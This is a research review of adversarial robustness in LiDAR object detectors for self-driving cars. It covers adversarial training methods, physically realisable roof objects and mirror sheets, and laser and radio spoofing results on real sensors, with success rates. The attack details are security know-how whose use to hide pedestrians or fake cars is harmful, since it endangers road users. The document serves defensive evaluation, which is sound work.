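BAFT gives every detector a higher clean score than ordinary adversarial training does, and on average it removes the clean loss. For 3DSSD, PointRCNN and PointPillars, it raises clean mAP by 0.5 to 1.4 points and lowers attacked mAP by 2 to 3 points, which is a small version of the trade-off that the theory describes. Voxel R-CNN and PV-RCNN improve on both measures, but their attacked scores are harder to trust than those of the other three detectors.

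When training uses scans with points removed, BAFT raises clean mAP for all eight detectors by 0.6 to 4.8 points over standard training, and scores under attack are on average the same as with ordinary adversarial training. When training uses scans with points added, BAFT only partly reverses the collapse in clean mAP for PointRCNN and 3DSSD, which recover to 63.1 and 54.7.

Much of BAFT's benefit may come from training on clean scans as well. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PDV by adding the clean and adversarial losses without weights. Clean mAP was 71.7 with ordinary adversarial training, 73.6 with the unweighted sum and 74.3 with BAFT, so the weights account for 0.7 of the 2.6 points gained.

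Simple addition scored 72.5 under attack, and BAFT scored 76.6. But BAFT scored higher under attack than on clean data, so its four-point advantage is weak evidence that it is more robust.

The weights also helped on clean scans, which is odd because altered scans should normally have the higher loss, so BAFT should put less emphasis on clean scans than simple addition does. One possible explanation is that the reversed shifts used against voxel detectors such as PDV can make detection easier. The clean scans would then have the higher loss and receive more weight. The weights during training would show whether this happened, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

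They also tested BAFT on five simulated faults: missing beams, snow, missing parts of objects, random jitter and crosstalk from other LiDARs. They report that detectors trained with BAFT consistently did better than those with standard training. For SECOND trained on removed points, mAP rose by 3.1 points with half of the 64 beams missing, by 3.6 with half of each object's points missing, and by only 0.9 in simulated snow.

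BAFT raised SECOND's clean score by 0.7, so hardly any of the gain in snow is specific to snow. The two larger gains are for faults that remove points, and the training also removed points. Training on randomly removed points might have produced similar gains, but the experiment did not include that control.

### Larger changes and more of them

A larger perturbation limit should reduce clean accuracy more, and the deformation method 3D-VField shows this on a small scale. Raising its limit from 30 cm to 40 cm lowered PointPillars' AP on ordinary KITTI cars by 1%, and raising it to 60 cm lowered AP by 1.7%. Lehner and colleagues attribute the drop to less plausible shapes.

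The number of deformed cars matters far more. Clean AP was unchanged with one deformed car per scan and fell by only 0.8 points with half the cars deformed. It collapsed when every car was deformed, which left the detector no ordinary cars to train on.

Training on even strong attacks lowers clean accuracy only slightly when they alter just one car per scan. When Lehner and colleagues trained PointPillars this way on four existing attacks, its clean AP fell by at most 0.7 points. Deformations that moved points by only a centimetre or two lowered it by about as much, so losses of this size may be due to chance.

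The score for one deformed car was unchanged only for cars of moderate difficulty. AP fell by 1.2 points on easy cars and rose by 1.0 on hard ones. The AP of SECOND and Part-A² changed by no more than about 0.1 points at any difficulty.

The method also made PointPillars slightly less sensitive to random changes, without lowering its clean AP on moderate-difficulty cars. Removing or adding 5% to 10% of the points inside car boxes lowered its AP to between 65 and 71, and training with deformed cars recovered 0.6 to 2.2 points of that loss.

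A given budget should also affect small objects more than large ones. A 10 cm shift is an eighth of the length of a typical pedestrian box but only about a fiftieth of the length of a car, and pedestrians usually have fewer points. In the fog study by Batten and Lomuscio, scores for pedestrians and cyclists were sensitive to the budget. A developer who sets the budget using only clean car AP could therefore miss a serious loss of accuracy on pedestrians.

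The fog study also suggests that clean examples protect clean accuracy, at least for cars. Car AP in clear weather fell when training used only adversarial scans, but rose above its standard-training level when clean scans were included. Cyclist detection did not benefit in this way.

### Starting with easier examples

Two methods from 2025 try to avoid losing clean accuracy by using curriculum learning, which presents easier training examples before harder ones. *INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks. The first, called the teacher, is trained to classify objects under many kinds of noise, so that it learns features that work for all of them. The gradients of its output then show which points matter most.

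The second network, the student, trains on scans in which these points are missing or displaced. At first, the method disturbs up to 90% of the points with weak noise. It gradually reduces this share to 50% while strengthening the noise, and a third network tries to find disturbances that increase the student's error. The student's loss also includes

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lVert \nabla_x f_S(x) - \nabla_x f_T(x) \rVert^2,$$

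which pushes the student (f_S) to depend on the same points as the teacher (f_T). A separate term measures the student's error on undisturbed scans, so clean data remain part of the training.

The table gives KITTI scores for cars, pedestrians and cyclists, in that order. "Curriculum only" leaves out the teacher's preparation. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or 10 cm if the unit is metres.

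| Test scans and training | PointPillars | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, standard | 77.3 / 52.3 / 62.7 | 78.6 / 53.0 / 67.1 |
| Half the points missing, standard | 56.1 / 34.2 / 51.6 | 65.3 / 37.1 / 54.2 |
| Half the points missing, curriculum only | 68.4 / 45.5 / 57.2 | 71.5 / 46.1 / 62.8 |
| Half the points missing, INTACT | 75.8 / 51.0 / 60.7 | 77.2 / 51.8 / 66.8 |
| Random noise, standard | 50.9 / 35.4 / 50.1 | 57.3 / 42.1 / 20.7 |
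| Random noise, INTACT | 73.0 / 50.7 / 59.9 | 76.5 / 50.5 / 66.2 |

After INTACT training, PointPillars scores within 2 points of its usual clean score on scans with half their points missing, and SECOND within 1.4. Darabi and colleagues don't report how the INTACT-trained detectors score on complete scans. Detectors normally do at least as well on complete scans as on incomplete ones, so the clean loss is probably no larger than these gaps. It could be larger, because some object classifiers trained on incomplete objects did slightly better on those than on complete ones.

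With newer detectors, INTACT recovers less of the accuracy lost on pedestrians. Noise lowered the pedestrian score of CenterFormer, a transformer-based detector, from 78.0 to 39.2, and INTACT raised it only to 52.9.

The tests use missing points and Gaussian noise, not an attack optimised against the trained detector, so they measure tolerance of sensor faults more than adversarial robustness. The standard detectors were not trained on such faults, which makes them easy to beat. A fairer baseline would be a detector trained on random noise and missing points of the same severity.

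The paper also reports two different gains for SECOND on buses in noisy scans from Argoverse, an American driving dataset. The score rises from 38.6 to 69.8 in the text but from 23.4 to 38.6 in the results table.

The other method, curriculum-guided adversarial learning (CGAL), changes the detector as well as its training. *Curriculum-Guided Adversarial Learning for Enhanced Robustness in 3D Object Detection* (2025) adds a block of radial basis function networks to PointPillars, just before the layers that predict boxes. Each unit in the block responds most strongly to inputs near a stored centre. For training, CGAL adds simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians to the scans and sorts the scans from easy to hard.

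Training has three stages. First, the original parts of PointPillars train on the sorted scans without any attack. Then the whole detector trains alternately on clean and attacked scans. Finally, the new block trains on attacked scans while the other parts stay fixed, which should protect what they learned from clean data.

The next table shows mAP under three sizes of attack.

| Version | Attack size 1 | Attack size 5 | Attack size 10 |
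|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 62.1 | 27.9 | 14.9 |
| With new block | 72.1 | 70.8 | 68.5 |
| With new block and adversarial curriculum | 73.5 | 71.7 | 68.8 |
| With new block and added objects, sorted | 91.7 | 89.5 | 86.9 |
| Complete method | 91.8 | 90.6 | 89.0 |

The new block provides nearly all the robustness, and the added objects provide most of the remaining accuracy. The adversarial curriculum contributes at most about 2 points. However, for the detector with only the new block at attack size 10, the paper reports 68.5 in one comparison and 65.0 in another, apparently with the same settings. Adversarial training therefore adds either 0.2 or 3.8 points at this attack size, depending on which figure is right.

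The tables include no clean scores after adversarial training. With the new block but no adversarial training or added objects, the detector scored 72.1 on clean scans. After the adversarial curriculum, it scored 73.5 under the weakest attack. This suggests little or no loss of clean accuracy, but the evidence is indirect.

The added objects raised PointPillars' clean mAP by 16.6 points, from 69.1 to 85.7, while ordinary object sampling added about 3 points in older detectors. A gain this large is hard to explain unless the test scans also contained simulated objects, but the paper describes the scores as results on KITTI validation scans.

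The paper tests CGAL only against variants of FGSM, which it acknowledges as a limitation. Two other networks help compute these attacks. Even a direct attack might have little gradient to follow, because a radial basis unit has almost none far from its centre. Testing with a many-step attack and a gradient-free one would show whether the new block resists altered scans or only makes harmful changes hard to find with gradients.

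### Training time

Adversarial training also requires more computation, taking roughly K + 1 times as long as ordinary training when each attack uses K gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues report no training times, but by this estimate their one-step training should take about twice as long as ordinary training, and training on their 40-step test attack would take about 41 times as long.

Robust training can also need more epochs, according to earlier work on images. If developers keep the number of epochs fixed, some of the drop in clean accuracy may come from unfinished training. Comparing clean accuracy at several stopping points would show how much.

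3D-VField avoids most of the extra computation by reusing deformations it learned once. In addition to the detector, INTACT has to train a teacher and a network that generates disturbances. Its gradient-matching term adds more computation because it requires derivatives of gradients. Darabi and colleagues call the method efficient but give no timings.

CGAL repeats each scan three times and generates attacks of several sizes. The paper notes that training takes longer, again without figures, and that the new block may also slow detection in the car. Adversarial training alone doesn't affect detection speed, because it changes the network's parameters and not its structure.

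### Clean scores compared

The scores below come from different datasets, classes and IoU thresholds, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. The last column gives the smallest and largest change in each experiment.

| Training | Example | Clean score before → after | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated fog | PV-RCNN, cars | 77.1 → 76.8 | −0.3 to +0.8, five detectors |
| One deformed car per scan | SECOND, moderate cars | 78.7 → 78.6 | −0.1 to +0.1, three detectors |
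| Clean plus adversarial fog scans | PointRCNN, easy cars | 68.9 → 72.2 | −4.6 to +3.3, three classes |
| Attacks that move points | SECOND, mAP | 69.6 → 65.6 | −4.3 to +2.3, eight detectors |
| Attacks that remove points | SECOND, mAP | 69.6 → 69.3 | −0.7 to +3.9, eight detectors |
| Attacks that add points | SECOND, mAP | 69.6 → 69.3 | −35.7 to +1.9, eight detectors |
| BAFT, moved points | SECOND, mAP | 69.6 → 70.4 | −2.1 to +4.2, eight detectors |
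| BAFT, removed points | SECOND, mAP | 69.6 → 70.3 | +0.6 to +4.8, eight detectors |
| BAFT, added points | SECOND, mAP | 69.6 → 69.9 | −16.8 to +2.3, eight detectors |
| INTACT | PointPillars, cars | 77.3 → not reported | – |
| CGAL | PointPillars with new block, mAP | 72.1 → not reported | – |

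## Does robust training protect against adversarial objects on the road?

An attacker needs access to the car's computer to shift or delete points in a recorded scan. An attacker on the road can instead place an object where the sensor will scan it. The attacker optimises the object's shape in simulation so that the detector misses the object itself or the car carrying it.

In simulation, training on scans with random objects on car roofs cut the success rate of adversarial rooftop objects from 77% to 14% without lowering clean accuracy. Several groups have shown that adversarial objects also work against real sensors. But no published study clearly shows that a detector trained to resist them does so on the road.

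### How a roof object hides a car

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) looked for a single shape that would hide any car from the detector when placed on its roof. They calculated where the laser beams would hit the object and added those points to KITTI scans. They then optimised the shape to lower the detector's confidence, using the same loss that 3D-VField later used to deform cars.

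An attack succeeded if the detector found the car without the object but produced no box with an IoU above 0.7 when the object was present. Tu and colleagues compared boxes only from above, so errors in height did not count. They tested PointRCNN, PointPillars and two versions of PIXOR, a voxel detector that predicts boxes on a top-down map. The standard version records whether each voxel contains points, and the other records how densely the points fill it.

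| Detector | Success rate, object optimised on the same detector | Success rate, object optimised on standard PIXOR |
|---|---|---|
| PIXOR, density version | 80.9% | 66.0% |
| PIXOR, standard version | 77.3% | – |
| PointPillars | 57.5% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 32.3% | 20.1% |

The often-quoted success rate of 80% therefore applies to one version of one detector. A plain sphere of the same size had little effect on that version, so the shape matters. PointRCNN was the hardest to fool, and the attack almost never worked on cars close to the sensor. Tu and colleagues think this is because PointRCNN proposes a box from every point on a car, and a nearby car has too many points for the attack to suppress all the boxes.

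Ordinary roof cargo can cause the same error without an attacker. An unmodified couch hid 23% of cars from standard PIXOR, and a canoe hid 27%. Moving points on their surfaces by at most 3 cm raised these rates to 69% for the couch and 60% for the canoe, although both objects were still clearly recognizable.

### Training with objects on the roof

Tu and colleagues then retrained standard PIXOR in two ways. For augmentation, they put a random solid shape on the roof of one random car in each scan. For adversarial training, they changed the shape during training to mislead the detector. Fully optimising a new shape for every training step would have taken too long, so they alternated one update of the shape with one update of the detector and restarted from a random shape every 30 steps.

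The table shows the share of cars that each object hid. The first column of results is for unmodified objects, and the others are for optimised ones.

| Object on the roof | Unmodified, standard training | Optimised, standard training | Optimised, augmentation | Optimised, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | – | 77.3% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% | 12.4% | 5.6% |
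| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 18.7% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% | 7.3% | 5.3% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

Clean AP was 74.4 with standard training, 74.9 with augmentation and 74.0 with adversarial training. Differences this small could be due to chance.

For the free shape, Tu and colleagues optimised a new object against each retrained detector, which is a much better test than reusing the old object. They do not say whether they did the same for the furniture. Their attack on standard PIXOR used a gradient-free search that repeatedly combined and modified the most successful shapes. If they used the same search on the retrained detectors, gradient masking can't explain the improvement. The search may still have missed a more effective shape, so 10.8% and 14.4% are minimum estimates of what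 an attacker could achieve.

Augmentation achieved about 95% of the reduction in attack success rate that adversarial training achieved against the free shape. This supports the view that roof objects fool detectors mainly because the training data contain few of them. After either kind of training, optimised furniture hid fewer cars than unmodified furniture had before. Adversarial training was noticeably better than augmentation only for couches and tables, where it lowered the success rate by a further 7 points.

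The canoe remained the most effective object after both kinds of training, possibly because of its length. It is 3.5 m long, while the random training shapes were usually less than 3 m across, assuming their dimensions are in metres. As with changes in car size, training may protect only within the range of sizes it covers.

This was a pilot study of one detector, one class and one object position. Tu and colleagues did not test whether the training helps against shifted points or objects beside the car. Attackers have such alternatives. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a road experiment in which two drones hovered at chosen positions, and the deception continued as the victim's car approached. *OBJVanish* (2025) generates complete 3D models of objects that detectors miss, instead of adding something to an existing car.

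Later papers describe the results of such training much less favourably. *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites Tu and colleagues' paper and two others as showing that training-based defences do not reduce attack success. The drop in attack success from 77% to 14% contradicts this, at least for Tu and colleagues' attack. The follow-up, *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), calls the benefit marginal, citing the 2024 paper. It also objects, more convincingly, that the defender has to guess which kind of object the attacker will use.

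### Do simulated objects fool real sensors?

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, provided early evidence that an object can be designed to evade LiDAR detection. They attacked the perception software of Baidu Apollo 2.0, an industrial self-driving platform, with objects meant to go undetected themselves rather than to hide a car. In simulation, the attack hid a 50 cm object in 32 of 45 combinations of position and angle, and a 75 cm object in 23 of 45.

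They then optimised an object to work over a range of positions and angles, 3D-printed it and drove past it in a car with a 64-beam LiDAR. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames, while it missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18. The difference is large, but the frames come from very few drives and successive frames are similar, so the 36 misses are much weaker evidence than misses in 36 separate trials would be.

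A printed object can also fail to fool a detector because a real LiDAR samples its surface differently from the simulation. In *AE-Morpher*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rebuilt adversarial objects from regular surfaces to reduce this difference. They write that fooling detectors in the physical world is still difficult.

Differences in set-up also make it hard to compare attacks. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a common test framework with public code. The framework optimises a roof object on KITTI and tests it on other KITTI scans, then on simulated scans from CARLA. Success is the percentage of AP that the detector loses. The next table gives this loss for 3D boxes at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

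| Detector | KITTI, plain sphere | KITTI, optimised object | CARLA, plain sphere | CARLA, optimised object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 35.2% | 48.3% | 56.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 38.7% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.5% | 47.0% | 46.1% |

Optimised objects lowered detection accuracy a lot in CARLA, but a plain sphere lowered it about as much for three of these four detectors. The effect that carried over to those three apparently came from having any unfamiliar object on the roof, and random augmentation should reduce it. Optimisation still mattered for PointRCNN and for PointPillars. In simulated traffic where a car cuts in ahead, PointPillars scored 0.61 mAP without an object, 0.58 with the sphere and 0.33 to 0.36 with optimised objects.

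Badly fitting boxes explain part of the drop in AP. On KITTI, the plain sphere lowered PointPillars' AP by 26% for 3D boxes but by only 7% for boxes seen from above. The detector probably included the sphere in the car's height, which spoils the 3D box but does not hide the car.

Cheng and colleagues also ran their own version of Tu and colleagues' attack, which lowered PointPillars' bird's-eye-view AP by 12%. Tu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 57.5%. Although the measures and optimisation methods differ, the 2020 success rates are a poor guide to how other versions of these detectors would perform.

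Several factors influenced success:

- Larger starting shapes generally did more damage.
- Lowering the detector's confidence in a car usually worked better than displacing its box, though no single loss was best for every detector.
- Objects with a larger area seen from above transferred better between detectors.
- Objects optimised on PointPillars transferred best, and those optimised on Voxel R-CNN transferred worst.

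As with shifted points, some transferred attacks were stronger than direct ones. An object optimised on PointRCNN lowered the AP of PointPillars by 57% and of SECOND by 27%, compared with 44% and 17% for objects optimised on those detectors. Tests of a retrained detector should therefore include transferred objects too.

In the much smaller physical part of the study, Cheng and colleagues printed one of their simulated objects, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They describe this as a successful transfer but give no success rate. They leave physical tests out of their formal protocol because of the cost and the lack of standard set-ups. They did not test a defence, and their digital tests set the strength of every return to zero, so those tests do not show how the object's material would affect a detector that uses return strength.

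### False cars caused by missing points

An adversarial object can also work by removing points. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) placed a flat mirrored sheet on the road. The sheet reflected the laser pulses away from the sensor and left a gap in the point cloud, similar to the empty area behind a parked car. Detectors trained on KITTI then detected a car where there was none, which could make a self-driving car brake suddenly.

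In simulation, the sheet fooled PointPillars at every distance from 11 to 21 m, and a version of SECOND at nearly every distance from 8 to 23 m. It never fooled PointRCNN, which detects objects from the points on them and so cannot detect one in a gap that has no points.

The physical test used a real sheet and a stationary LiDAR, with 50 scans at each distance.

| Detector | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
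|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The attack works on a real sensor, but over a much shorter range than in simulation. At 15 m, the success rate for SECOND was close to 100% in simulation and zero on the real sensor. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to measurement noise. A defence that works in simulation could similarly hold at one distance on a real sensor and fail a few metres away.

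Their defence works without retraining the detector. It counts the points inside each predicted box, leaving out those near the ground, and discards boxes whose count falls below a threshold. With settings chosen on the same 111 frames used for the test, it removed the false car in every frame, and AP on KITTI changed by less than 0.02 points. They did not test it against an attacker who knows the rule. In a separate test that combined LiDAR with a camera, a high threshold sometimes removed real cars from the LiDAR results, although the camera still detected them.

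Their results on training data are more relevant here. The LiDAR recorded no points on 332 of the 28,242 cars that KITTI's annotators labelled. A detector trained on such labels can learn to predict a car from a gap alone. PointPillars resisted the attack when trained on nuScenes or the Lyft dataset, which label only objects with LiDAR points.

Those detectors also differ in other ways, because their training data come from other sensors. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore removed this type of label from KITTI and retrained PointPillars, which eliminated most of its weakness to the attack without any adversarial examples. The retrained detectors do not seem to have been tested against the real sheet, though. Removing the labels also has a drawback, since labels for hidden cars help a self-driving system keep track of vehicles that briefly disappear from view.

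### Has anyone tested a robustly trained detector on the road?

Studies by Cao, Cheng, Kobayashi and their colleagues each provide evidence that attacks can transfer from simulation to a real sensor. To find out whether robustness gained through training also transfers, researchers would have to retrain a detector, optimise a new object against it, build the object and scan it with a real LiDAR. None of these three studies did this, and Tu and colleagues tested only in simulation. As of late 2026, no published study appears to clearly report such a test.

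*Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. Its defence, Hyper3Def, repeatedly generates detectors with new parameters and combines their results, so that an attacker doesn't know which detector to optimise against. Xu, Guo and colleagues used KITTI to compare Hyper3Def with adversarial training under three attacks: hiding a car with objects, hiding a car with lasers, and creating a false car with lasers.

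The attacker in this comparison knew which attacks the training had covered and could choose another. Against this attacker, adversarial training worked best when it covered all three attacks, but it still protected less well than Hyper3Def. Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training works best when the attacker has only one option. They also used objects to hide a real car from their own LiDAR and from another team's vehicle. The good road performance they report is for Hyper3Def, not adversarial training.

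Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect evidence that training on simulated objects can help on the road. They used KITTI scans with simulated adversarial objects to train a separate network that filters each scan before an unmodified detector processes it. When there is a cluster of points ahead but no bounding box, the network estimates the surface of a possible car and removes points that lie too far from it.

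They then tested the filter with PIXOR on a real road. One attack used pieces of cardboard placed around a parked saloon car. The other used an exercise ball on the roof to trigger a backdoor, an error that the attacker had planted by tampering with the detector's training data. In frames where the attack had succeeded, PIXOR with the filter found the car 87% to 93% of the time across three locations. Each figure is based on 30 frames, so the highest and lowest differ by two frames. Detection was almost as good when both cars were moving. For a van, the detection rate was 80%, even after they had added scans of vans to the training data.

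The filter also worked fairly well without examples of real attacks. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained it on random clusters of points, it detected 72% to 90% of hidden cars in simulated tests of the cardboard attack, depending on the distance and the cluster. When trained on the actual attacks, it detected 90% to 93%. As in Tu and colleagues' pilot study, most of the benefit came from training on unfamiliar objects of any kind, and optimised objects added less.

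This is encouraging for simple augmentation, but the filter removes points rather than making the detector tolerate them. The attacks also followed their original designs and targeted PIXOR, not the filter. An object optimised against both might be more effective, but the road tests did not include one.

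## Does robust training protect against laser attacks on the sensor?

An attacker can also deceive a LiDAR by sending signals into the sensor, without placing anything on the road. Point injection makes the sensor record points where there is nothing, for example in the shape of a car. Point removal makes it lose the echoes from a real car or pedestrian. Neither kind of spoofing requires knowledge of the detector, because both falsify the scan before the detector receives it.

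No published study appears to have trained a detector on simulated weather, deformed cars or gradient-based attacks and then tested it against spoofing, either in simulation or on a real sensor. The indirect evidence gives little reason to expect much protection. Training can help a detector find a car from the few points an attack leaves behind, but a detector that needs only a few points is also easier to fool with a fake car.

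### Why spoofing differs from shifting points

A shift of up to 10 cm leaves each car with about as many points as before, in nearly the same place, whereas spoofing creates or erases whole objects. If an attacker removes every point on a pedestrian, the scan shows an empty road, and if the attacker injects a perfect copy of a car, the scan shows a car on the road. No training can teach a detector to correct such a scan if the detector has no other information.

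Training can therefore help only when the forgery is incomplete. Suppose a real car has N points and one attack removes a share p of them, while another attack injects m points in the shape of a car. A very simple detector might report a car whenever it finds at least τ points in the right shape. It resists both attacks only if

$$m < \tau \le (1-p)N.$$

If the attack removes 90% of a real car's 1,000 points, 100 remain. If the false car has 150 points, no threshold τ can accept the real car and reject the false one. A threshold of 100 accepts both, and a threshold above 150 rejects both.

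A real detector can also use clues from the surroundings. A removal attack also removes most of the road around the car, while a sparse false car leaves the background visible between its points. A nearby car should have few points only if something stands in front of it, and a solid car should block the laser's view of its own interior. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that the leading detectors of the time ignored such clues and accepted sparse false cars that broke both rules.

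An attacker can hide an object by adding points inside it, where a real object would have none. In *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021), a budget of 200 points lowered PointRCNN's AP from 78.6 to 31.1 on cars of moderate difficulty and from 56.3 to 9.4 on cyclists. This attack depends on placing points precisely. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) says that attacks that remove everything in a sector of the sensor's view are more powerful. It also notes that researchers generally consider hiding a real object more dangerous than creating a false one, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

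### What attacks on real sensors have achieved

Researchers could inject only about 10 points into a scan in 2017 and about 200 by 2020. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) raised this to 4,200 points, enough to form chosen shapes. Its attacks hid objects and created false ones in tests with two commercial LiDARs and three detectors. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports a 92.7% success rate in removing 90% of a target's points from the view of a vehicle moving at no more than 5 km/h.

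In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) drove a car at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside a private test road and spoofed the car's LiDAR from the roadside. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian in at least 96% of scans until the car was 20 m away, roughly its braking distance. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian in every scan between 10 and 40 m.

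A second test used a newer sensor with some built-in protection. The attack hid the pedestrian in every scan beyond 40 m at 60 km/h, but in only half the scans between 20 and 30 m. This result is harder to interpret because, even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian in about half the scans at that distance.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m from an inflatable car. Under a removal attack, it drove into the car at about 5 km/h. In another test, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. Robust training would not have applied here, because Autoware found obstacles in these tests by grouping neighbouring points rather than with a trained neural network.

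Attackers can use radio waves instead of lasers. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) interfered with the electronics of five commercial LiDARs. They injected over 16,000 points into one older LiDAR model, hid objects, and made two models shut down until someone restarted them. A milder form of the attack only distorted distances, by up to 10 cm. Of all these attacks, this one most resembles the small shifts used in adversarial training.

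### How newer sensors limit the attacker

Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict where a false point will appear. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which marks the pulses and rejects echoes without the right mark. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also make spoofing harder.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured how well an attacker could inject points into seven LiDARs. They could inject a shape of their choice into only one, an older model that much of the earlier research had used. Even on that model, individual points were off by about 10 cm, and the whole shape moved by about 35 cm from one scan to the next. An attack that depends on moving points by exact distances of a few centimetres would therefore be difficult to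 carry out with a laser, but injecting a complete car shape needs much less precision.

Removal attacks were still possible on most of the newer sensors, because the attacker doesn't need to control where the false points go. In one test, such an attack hid five real cars from Apollo's version of PointPillars for over ten seconds.

The sensor with fingerprinting resisted attacks better because the attacker could change only about 100 points per scan. In simulations, this limit lowered the success rate of removal attacks by 63% on average but that of injection attacks by only 3%. A nearby car is usually still detected after losing 100 points, while injecting that many is often enough to cause a false detection.

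This protection did not last long. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues later removed 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector of the same sensor's view, but only 38% in a 60-degree sector. On another sensor that uses fingerprinting, they removed 90% across 60 degrees, so how well a detector withstands the attack depends heavily on which LiDAR it uses.

### ATLAS: nine detectors under simulated spoofing

Most spoofing studies tested older detectors that process one scan at a time. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to test newer ones. They applied twelve simulated attacks to the validation scans of the Waymo dataset, which produced more than 460,000 point clouds. In each attack, 32 normal scans alternate with 32 attacked ones, and each set lasts about 3 seconds.

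To simulate an injection attack, ATLAS takes the LiDAR points of a real Waymo car and places them 15 to 20 m ahead of the vehicle. The false car has 100 to 1,000 points and stays either at a constant distance from the vehicle or at a fixed place on the road. The simulation deletes false points that a real object would hide and real points that the false car would hide.

For removal, ATLAS deletes points at random in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, centred on a real vehicle. The share of points removed comes from the hardware tests of Sato, Suzuki and colleagues.

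The table shows attack success rates. An injection succeeds if the detector puts a box on the false car with an IoU of at least 0.7. A removal succeeds if no box reaches that IoU with the real target. The injection column is for the hardest setting with a fixed location, in which the false car has 500 to 1,000 points.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean mAP | Injection | Removal, 20° | Removal, 60° |
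|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 100% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 33% | 99% | 74% |
| CenterFormer | 1 | 69.9 | 34% | 100% | 73% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 100% | 71% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 100% | 68% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 94% | 59% |
| MSF-4f | 4 | 74.7 | 46% | 100% | 53% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 99% | 54% |

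The results of removal attacks depend mostly on whether the last few points are removed. In the hardware tests, the attack removed every point in a 20-degree sector but only 90% of those in a 60-degree sector. None of the nine detectors withstands the narrower attack, and they perform differently only when some of the target's points remain.

Ordinary accuracy scores barely reflect these false detections. PTT accepts half of the false cars in this setting, yet its mAP is 74.9 with and without the attack. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't reliably remove the false cars, because most detectors assigned confidence above 0.7 to at least a fifth of those they accepted. LoGoNet's camera input did not help it reject them because, according to Zhang, Panse and colleagues, the model uses images to improve LiDAR features and does not check whether the two sensors agree.

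They conclude that detectors with better clean scores resist removal better but are more vulnerable to injection. Across the nine detectors, the rankings for resistance to each attack have a strong negative relationship (R² = 0.87). However, the number of scans seems to matter more than clean accuracy. DSVT's clean score is almost 5 points higher than CenterPoint-4f's, but it resists injection better and removal worse. The nine detectors are also not independent, since both versions of MSF and PTT take their initial boxes from CenterPoint-4f.

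The scoring rules may also create part of the pattern. The false cars are recordings of real cars, so fitting a good box to one is nearly the same task as detecting a real car. A less accurate detector might accept the same false car but fit the box poorly, and ATLAS would count that attack as a failure. The definition of a successful removal does not exclude vehicles that the detector would have missed without the attack, which favours accurate detectors. Counting any overlapping box as a detection and excluding objects missed on the clean scan would show how much of the pattern remains.

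ATLAS probably also describes a more capable attacker than many vehicles would face. To create its false cars, an attacker must control the shape of the injected points, which Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues achieved on only one older sensor. Its removal rates come from the more vulnerable of the two fingerprinting LiDARs that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues compared. Neither group tested Waymo's own LiDARs, which are not on sale.

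### Does object sampling cause the weakness to injection?

Zhang, Panse and colleagues trace the weakness to the cars that object sampling pastes into training scans. A pasted car often could not appear that way in a real scan, because the program may put it behind a wall or leave points visible behind it. The detector still learns to label it as a car. A laser attack also inserts a car-shaped set of points into a scan, so the detector may have learned to accept such fake cars.

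The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Zhang, Panse and colleagues considered object sampling and some detectors' memory of earlier scans as possible causes. To separate the two, they added a memory module called Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT) to PHiM, which processes each scan sector by sector. LOT predicts which places should contain objects, compares that prediction with the current measurements, and filters out doubtful parts before detection.

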